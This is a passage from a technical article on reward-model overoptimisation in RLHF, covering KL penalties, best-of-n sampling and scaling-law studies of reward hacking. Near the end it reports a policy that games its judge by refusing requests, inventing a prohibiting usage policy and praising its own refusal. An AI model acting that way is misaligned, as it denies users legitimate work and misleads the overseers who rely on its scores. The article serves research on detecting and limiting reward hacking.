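| Exploit | 0.09 | 2 | −1 |
| Rare good response | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |

The reward model scores the ordinary and good responses correctly but scores the exploit 3 too high. Before training, the average true reward is −0.09 + 0.02 = −0.07.

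At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities of the exploit and the good response by e², or 7.39, and leaves the ordinary response at 0.90. The three values are 0.900, 0.665 and 0.074, which add up to Z = 1.639. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.549, 0.406 and 0.045. The KL divergence is only 0.41 nats and the average proxy reward rises from 0.20 to 0.90, but the average true reward falls to −0.32.

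Other values of β do not solve the problem:

| β | Ordinary | Exploit | Good | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.07 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 0.41 | 0.90 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.773 | 0.086 | 1.58 | 1.72 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 2.00 | −0.70 |

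The exploit stays nine times as common as the good response in every row because the two have the same proxy reward. Strengthening the penalty only reduces the loss of true reward, and the best choice is not to train at all, even though a policy that always gave the good response would earn a true reward of 2.

The policy that always gives the good response is 4.6 nats from the reference policy, while the one that always gives the exploit is 2.4 nats away. Either would raise the average proxy reward from 0.20 to 2. The penalised objective is therefore higher for the all-exploit policy than for no training whenever β is below 0.75, but higher for the all-good policy than for no training only when β is below 0.39. Between those values, only the all-exploit policy scores better than no training.

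β = 1 is too small for the exploit, whose probability more than quadruples. It is also too large for the good response. If the reward model were perfect and scored the exploit at −1, training at β = 1 would still give the good response only 7 per cent of the time, while β = 0.05 would give it almost always. The same weight under-corrects for one response and over-corrects for the other.

The example is deliberately unfavourable to the penalty, because the reference policy gives the exploit more often than the good response. If their reference probabilities were swapped, training at β = 1 would raise the average true reward from 0.17 to 0.77. The penalty works well when the reward model's mistakes are on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is the assumption behind the pessimistic argument.

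Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In the example, a second round at β = 1, starting from the result of the first, gives exactly the β = 0.5 row. In general, *i* rounds at β have the same optimum as a single round at β/*i*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares these resets with a schedule that lowers β to match, and finds that the resets do better even though both methods have the same optimum. The paper suggests that this is because a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model was found to be good in the previous round, while lowering β does not.

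### What happens without the penalty

The penalty looked essential in early experiments. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it from a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Xu and colleagues' PPO policy also collapsed without a penalty. But a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed that the penalty could not make up for a wrong reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write nothing else. Staying near the reference policy kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content.

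*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that human ratings were poor both with no penalty and at β = 2, and were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02. PPO also lowered the scores of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public language benchmarks. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, did not restore them, but mixing pretraining text into the training did.

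The 2023 study by Sun and colleagues is the best-known early case in which removing the penalty did no harm, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Only about 0.2 per cent of the parameters changed. Other language models, standing in for human judges, compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model:

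| Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Log-ratio | 46.7 |
| Log-ratio with negative values set to zero | 47.5 |

Removing the penalty let the true KL divergence grow to about six times its size under the standard log-ratio penalty. But win rates were highest at moderate divergences, about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response), and fell when training went further. Sun and colleagues suspected that the frozen weights also restrained the model. They lacked the resources to test this by training the full model without a penalty, so their result does not show that ordinary PPO is safe without one.

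How much penalty a run needs also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance held up much better and reached a higher level at a smaller β. This fits the pessimistic reading, on which a more accurate reward model needs a smaller discount. One benchmark score kept rising at the lowest β, but GPT-4 judged that benchmark and had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models. The benchmark may therefore share the reward models' biases, in which case it cannot show whether the policy is exploiting them.

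When He and colleagues trained an image generator to render legible text, the penalty slowed learning but prevented a fall in predicted human preference. Without the penalty, the legibility score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the score from a human-preference model not used in training fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With β = 0.01, legibility reached only 0.86 and the preference score rose slightly, to 9.89. In another test, they trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model drew correctly 1 per cent of the time. After training, accuracy was 28 per cent without a penalty, 27 per cent at β = 0.01 and 9 per cent at β = 0.04. The larger weight held back a useful skill that the reference model almost entirely lacked, much as β = 1 held back the rare good response.

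In some recent runs the penalty has made little difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a language model judge that scored responses without reasoning first. The policy exploited the judge in a similar way with no penalty and with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. It received high scores from the judge, while its scores from the much larger model that supplied the true reward fell. They note that this agrees with an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

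Liu and colleagues did not test a β above 0.1, and a larger one might have kept the policy closer to the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar sweep on a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model trained with a variant of GRPO. In that sweep, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference policy but also restricted the search for better summaries, because the penalty discourages helpful and harmful departures alike.

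## How best-of-n sampling limits divergence without a penalty

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this changes how responses are chosen and leaves the model unchanged, though the result is still a policy with a measurable KL divergence from the reference. The choice of n, rather than a penalty coefficient β, controls this divergence. At n = 1 the user gets an ordinary sample from the reference policy, and a larger n shifts the output further towards responses the reward model scores highly, so a small n is the pessimistic choice.

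Best-of-n can select a response only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore cannot make any response more than n times as common as it is under the reference policy, however high its proxy reward. In an earlier example, the reward model gave 10 points too many to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. The optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives that response almost every time, while best-of-64 gives it about once in 16,000 prompts. Raising the score to 1,000 would not change the best-of-64 rate, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores.

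### The KL formula

The same reasoning gives a formula for the KL divergence. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. If no response ever comes up twice, a single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability $u^n$, so the winner's u has density $nu^{n-1}$. Best-of-n is therefore $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as the reference policy to give a response at that rank, a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves formally. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over the winners:

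$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 \ln u\; n u^{n-1}\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that the integral equals −1/n.

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998 |

The win rate is how often the best-of-n response beats a single reference response when the two are compared by proxy reward. It is at most n/(n+1).

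Each extra nat of divergence from the reference policy requires about 2.7 times as many responses, so limits on compute alone keep best-of-n near that policy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO without a penalty ended up about 200 nats away. Best-of-n would need more than 10⁸⁷ responses per prompt to get that far.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound. Researchers, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their comparison of best-of-n with PPO, had often treated it as exact. In the counterexample, the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, and one is better. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better one almost every time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing.

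The formula's error depends on how often the same response is sampled twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For paragraph-length answers with δ at one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.01 nats at n = 64, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate that also uses the winning response's probability under the reference policy.

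An upper bound on the divergence errs in the safe direction for a pessimist. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the entropy inequality limits the average overestimate to σ√(2·KL), or 2.5σ at n = 64 and 3.4σ at n = 1,000. These limits are close to the worst case, in which all the responses are equally good and differ only in their errors, and the winner is overrated by an average of 2.3σ at n = 64 and 3.2σ at n = 1,000. In comparisons with PPO, however, the formula can make best-of-n look further from the reference policy than it is.

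### Why the guard weakens as n grows

A larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose such responses make up 0.1 per cent of the reference policy's output and outscore everything else. Best-of-n then returns an overrated response 0.4 per cent of the time at n = 4, 6 per cent at n = 64 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000.

The errors that matter are also hard to see in ordinary tests of reward models. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1 per cent of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that a reward model can be wrong about that top 1 per cent and still do well on benchmarks, which average over all responses.

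Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so if it rises and then falls, it never recovers. This claim is too strong, as an example shows. Suppose a response is correct if its proxy reward is between the 20th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 70 per cent at n = 1, 77 per cent at n = 2, 6 per cent at n = 64 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version that allows for this, in which the true reward under best-of-n can have no more turning points than the curve of average true reward against proxy reward rank. If a higher proxy reward always means a better response on average, increasing n never lowers the average true reward.

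They also checked how often real reward models fail in this way, using 13 learned reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in Python programming, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, any n above 1 reduced accuracy, and the loss by n = 32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points. This is reassuring about the other four tasks, but only up to n = 32, because a fault in the top 0.1 per cent of scores would barely show in samples of that size.

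Best-of-n sampling still requires a choice of n, and the proxy reward can't guide that choice because it always rises with n. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism to the choice of n. From logged responses with known true rewards, they estimate how much each n improves on the reference policy and compute a lower confidence bound for each estimate. They choose the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this led to fewer harmful choices than taking the n with the highest estimate.

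### Huang and colleagues' analysis

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how far best-of-n can fall short of a good policy and proposes an alternative. It assumes that true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. An algorithm can draw responses from the reference policy and see their proxy rewards and probabilities, but never their true rewards. The paper measures the reward model's quality by its root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's responses. The algorithm's regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of the good policy it is compared with. The coverage coefficient C is large when the good policy often gives responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

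Once n is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a misjudged response up to n times as common. Suppose that 1 per cent of responses are worth 0 but score 0.5, while the rest are worth 0.4 and score 0.4. Then ε is 0.05. The bad responses lower the expected value of a single draw by 0.004, but best-of-100 returns one of them 63 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected value by 0.25.

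Huang and colleagues prove that the second term is unavoidable. For any n and any ε up to 0.25, there is a problem on which the regret of best-of-n is at least about √n·ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The problem can be different for each n, so the theorem does not imply that best-of-n eventually fails with every reward model, but knowing ε alone is not enough to rule out such a failure. Even with the best n, the regret bound shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible algorithm achieves ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

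Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the amount of caution. It replaces the KL penalty with one on chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average probability ratio instead of its logarithm. The best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above a threshold, and no longer exponentially. The algorithm samples from this policy in three steps:

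1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights, $\max(0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta)$, average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through the responses in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

For example, suppose four responses have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. At β = 0.5, λ is 0.05 and the weights are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9. At β = 0.1, λ rises to 0.6 and only the top response has any weight, so the algorithm behaves like best-of-n.

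With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so drawing more samples does not invalidate it, although performance can still drop if it was better than the guarantee. The right β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown, so in practice developers have to tune it.

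Huang and colleagues tested both methods on small open models from 2023 and 2024, with n = 8,192. These are some of the changes in accuracy relative to the reference policy, in per cent:

| Model | Task | Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | OASST (1.4B) | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | ArmoRM (8B) | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | OASST (1.4B) | −20.1 | +10.3 |
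| Mistral 7B | MATH | ArmoRM (8B) | +102.1 | +91.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | ArmoRM (8B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism turned losses into small gains with the weak reward model but reduced the gains with the strong one. The comparison favours the new method because the table reports results for its best β but uses a fixed n for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues expected this because, in their theory, best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. They think a finer measure of quality, such as whether a whole proof is correct, might reveal a difference between the methods, but they did not test one.

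### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a simpler change. It draws n responses and, instead of always returning the top one, returns one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. As β approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it becomes the reference policy. For any β in between, the result approaches the optimal KL-penalised policy as n grows, so soft best-of-n can approximate the policy that PPO is meant to find without training it.

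A weak penalty requires many responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL gap remaining after n responses is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$. At β = 0.5, about 140 responses guarantee a gap below 0.01 nats, while β = 0.1 requires about 550,000.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on a proxy they had constructed to be perfect except on the top 5 per cent of responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. With a well-chosen β, soft best-of-n achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. However, they needed true rewards to find that β, and anyone who has those can also use them to choose a better n. In Gui and colleagues' tests, capping n did about as well as soft best-of-n, with each gaining about 9 percentage points over plain best-of-32 on the six faulty combinations. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also finds that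 soft best-of-n helps when the reward model is weak.

Soft best-of-n also has a weaker cap on rare responses than inference-time pessimism does. Suppose one response in 1,000 is overrated and scores 1, while the rest score 0. With β = 0.1 and an unlimited sample, ordinary best-of-n always returns an overrated response, soft best-of-n does so 96 per cent of the time, and inference-time pessimism does so only 1.1 per cent of the time. The penalties in soft best-of-n and inference-time pessimism measure different things, so the same β does not mean the same caution. But inference-time pessimism would return these responses just as rarely if they deserved their score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore discounts the rewards of individual responses instead.

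### What n draws can contain

All these methods can return only responses sampled from the reference policy. A response with a probability of 1 per cent has a 4 per cent chance of appearing in 4 draws, a 47 per cent chance in 64 and a 95 per cent chance in about 300. Even a perfect reward model would not change these chances. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) measures this limit with Pass@N, the probability that at least one of N responses is correct, which is the upper limit on best-of-n accuracy with any reward model. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a relatively weak maths model, Pass@N was low at 8 responses and much higher at 128.

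Training does not have this limit because, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes, the responses come from a policy that changes as it learns. When PPO samples a rare response and rewards it, that response becomes more likely to appear in the next batch. The policy can therefore learn to give answers that the reference policy would almost never produce, whether they are good or only overrated.

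## How true quality changes as KL grows

The entropy inequality limits how far the reward model can overrate a policy at a given distance from the reference policy, but how true quality changes as that distance grows has to be found by experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that many later studies copy.

### A reward model in place of people

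Plotting true reward against KL takes many human labels, because each point on the curve needs a precise average. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, counting the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Gold scores are scaled so that the reference policy averages 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

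One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers, among others:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise with n, while the gold score falls and then rises again. The curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as preferring the pothole to the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels, not any further gap between the labels and what people really want.

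### The two curves and their peaks

On average, the gold score rose with KL and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for best-of-n and another for PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

The αs and βs are constants fitted to the data, and these βs are unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the gain erodes.

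The team found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite. The alternatives they tried either predicted worse at large distances or needed an extra constant.

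True quality peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) For PPO the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and its height is β times this value of d.

As an illustration, suppose that best-of-n has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and PPO has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

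| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4.5 | – | 0.90 (peak) |
| 49 | 7 | – | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | – | 0.00 |

With best-of-n, true quality peaks at a KL of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and falls back to its starting level at 16 nats. For any α and β, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and PPO does so at about 7.4 times.

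The position of PPO's peak is very sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent. Reducing β by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.07. This makes the best stopping point hard to predict from earlier runs. But the curve is fairly flat near its peak, so in the example any KL between 9 and 49 nats gives a gold score within about 0.12 of the maximum.

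### Why the curve turns down

Noise in the reward model is enough to explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be 1 point better than the mean. Half the apparent gain is real however hard one optimises, so the true reward never falls.

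The measured curves do fall, so there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. In their example, longer answers won in the training data, and the reward model keeps giving higher scores for length past the point where it helps. They attribute most of the β term to such errors, which are the ones pessimism is supposed to guard against. β shrank smoothly as reward models got larger.

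The curves also show roughly what shape a pessimistic discount should have. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rise about in proportion to d. The gap between proxy and gold is therefore some multiple of d, plus β times d² for best-of-n or β times d ln d for PPO. Since d² is the KL divergence, a KL penalty has about the right shape for best-of-n at large d. For PPO, the penalty grows faster than the gap, so a weight that gives the right discount at 50 nats discounts too little at 10 nats and too much at 200.

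### What moves the peak

Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the fitted constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it considerably.

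Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. If this held generally, a safe KL would depend on the reward model, and a team could keep the same KL budget when it changed the policy.

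In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained summarisation models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. At the same low learning rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, while the middle one overoptimised badly. With a KL penalty, the largest model trained stably and used little KL. They conclude that the effective KL budget varies with model size. But they ran each setting only once, and in the pipeline they describe, the reward model starts from the policy's weights, so the reward model may have caused the difference.

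Fresh labels should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into *k* equal rounds, and training a new reward model for each, would raise the gold score by β*d* ln *k* if the constants stayed the same. In the PPO example, three rounds instead of one would roughly double the score at 20 nats. They expected the formula to fail for large *k*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds with a gold reward model and found that overoptimisation shrank, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust method, although it left less room for optimisation.

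### The penalty as early stopping

None of the PPO runs described so far had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold score against KL, all the runs followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL.

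At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs, as one would expect from an objective that rewards getting the most proxy reward out of each nat. Their gold reward was not measurably higher, so the reward model overrated the penalised policies by more. The team therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

This result is awkward for the pessimistic interpretation. The penalty limited the damage, since a policy that stops before the peak avoids the fall that follows, but it did not steer the policy towards responses with more reliable scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it restricts how far the policy can move but leaves the faulty reward unchanged.

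Early stopping is still useful, and a penalty is a convenient way to get it. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so someone had to decide when to halt the run. With a strong enough penalty, KL levelled off without intervention. In either case, the developer has to know the KL at which true quality peaks, and the penalty does not help find it.

Gao and colleagues cautioned that they had seen some evidence that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they had mostly used default PPO settings. They noted that PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, but they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

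### Later tests of the penalty

Liu and colleagues found reward hacking at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 in their March 2026 sweep. If a penalty works like early stopping, none of these weights was large enough to stop the policy before its gold score fell.

In their appendix, they write that all the policies "exhibit similar reward-hacking behaviors" whatever the weight. Just before that, they write that policies could reach high scores from the training judge when the weight was "larger than 0.01". They probably meant "smaller", since a stronger penalty makes high scores harder to reach. If so, the strongest penalties did hold the judge's scores down somewhat, and the behaviors they call "similar" varied somewhat between runs.

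The weights are also hard to compare with those in PPO studies, because GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. If that standard deviation is typically half a point on the judge's scale of 0 to 9, a weight of 0.1 subtracts only 0.05 points per nat, so a one-point gain offsets the penalty for 20 nats. The sweep is good evidence that small penalties can fail, but it covered only one judge and one policy and is weak evidence about larger penalties.

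Results in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* point the other way. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, and stopped every run early on the basis of its win rate during training. The models then won this share of comparisons with reference answers:

| Model size | Before RL (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) |
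|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |

The penalty helped at all three model sizes. This suggests that it does more than stop training early, because runs that stop early anyway would not need it for that. The comparison favours the penalty a little, because the researchers tuned its weight for each model size and the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting. They also repeated the whole pipeline only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

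Their summarisation experiment tests the shared curve more directly by plotting the score from an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model against KL from the original policy. Resetting the reference policy gave higher gold scores than any fixed penalty weight. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 78.1 per cent with resets and 62.2 per cent with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets made no difference for the larger of two Qwen models. So gold score is not a function of KL alone, even for one reward model and one starting policy. The single curve that Gao and colleagues found probably depends on keeping the reference policy fixed, and perhaps on their PPO settings as well.

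### Why KL cannot compare methods

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak true quality and to fall from it. At 10 nats, best-of-n has drawn 60,000 responses per prompt, while the PPO policy in the example above has not yet reached its peak. PPO has overoptimised less at 10 nats, and best-of-n rarely goes that far, but neither fact shows that one method is safer or more cautious than the other.

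The difference comes from how each method uses KL. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its rank by proxy reward, so all of its KL goes into selecting for reward. PPO updates a network's weights step by step, which has many side effects. Suppose the reference policy makes 20 independent choices of style in each answer, such as whether to use a contraction, with two equally likely options for each. A policy that always makes the same 20 choices has moved 13.9 nats from the reference, even if no reader cares about any of them. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or true score. They add that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

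The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. When KL is used as a form of pessimism, the same KL can therefore correspond to different amounts of uncertainty under different algorithms, and a KL budget that suits one can be far too tight or too loose for another.

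### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It inverts the formula for the optimal policy, treating the log-ratio of policy to reference, multiplied by the penalty weight, as the reward. It adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which response people preferred. Because there is no separate reward model to exploit, DPO might seem to avoid overoptimisation.

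Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs with these algorithms. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained each combination of model size and method with seven penalty weights, which produced policies at different distances from the reference policy. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL grew, win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a weak penalty, they often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

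Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that the win rate rises and then falls as KL grows, and that the square root of KL is a natural scale for this curve, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is more accurate.

Quality fell more steeply in some cases than in others. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for a preference for long summaries changed the curve, but quality still rose and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. That slightly overstates the consistency,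 since Gui and colleagues rarely found the highest-scoring responses to be worse than average.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to what the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses and the dataset has two comparisons, in which the first response beats the second once and loses to it once. DPO fits this data best by giving those two responses equal probability. The loss is the same whether each gets half or each gets almost nothing and the third response, which nobody has judged, gets nearly everything. In a small simulated task, they found that all three methods moved probability to sequences missing from the data. Pessimism addresses this problem in offline learning, and the problem arises here even though the KL penalty is part of DPO's derivation.

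### When the gold score keeps rising

All these studies measure quality with a gold model or a language model judge, which a policy can also learn to exploit. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score and had been taught to imitate the reasoning of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The policies' gold scores rose throughout training, so overoptimisation appears to have disappeared on a plot of gold score against KL.

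The responses show otherwise. In all of the more than 100 responses that the researchers examined, one policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal. The trick also worked on other judges. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored about 90 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of much stronger models. A fall in the gold model's score is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but a continued rise is evidence of better quality only to the extent that the gold model can be trusted.

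### How large a KL budget the data justify

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how the right distance from the reference policy depends on the amount of preference data. Their answer is that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

As long as the KL budget K is below ln M, increasing it allows a larger gain. Once K exceeds ln M, the data limit the gain, and increasing K further achieves nothing.

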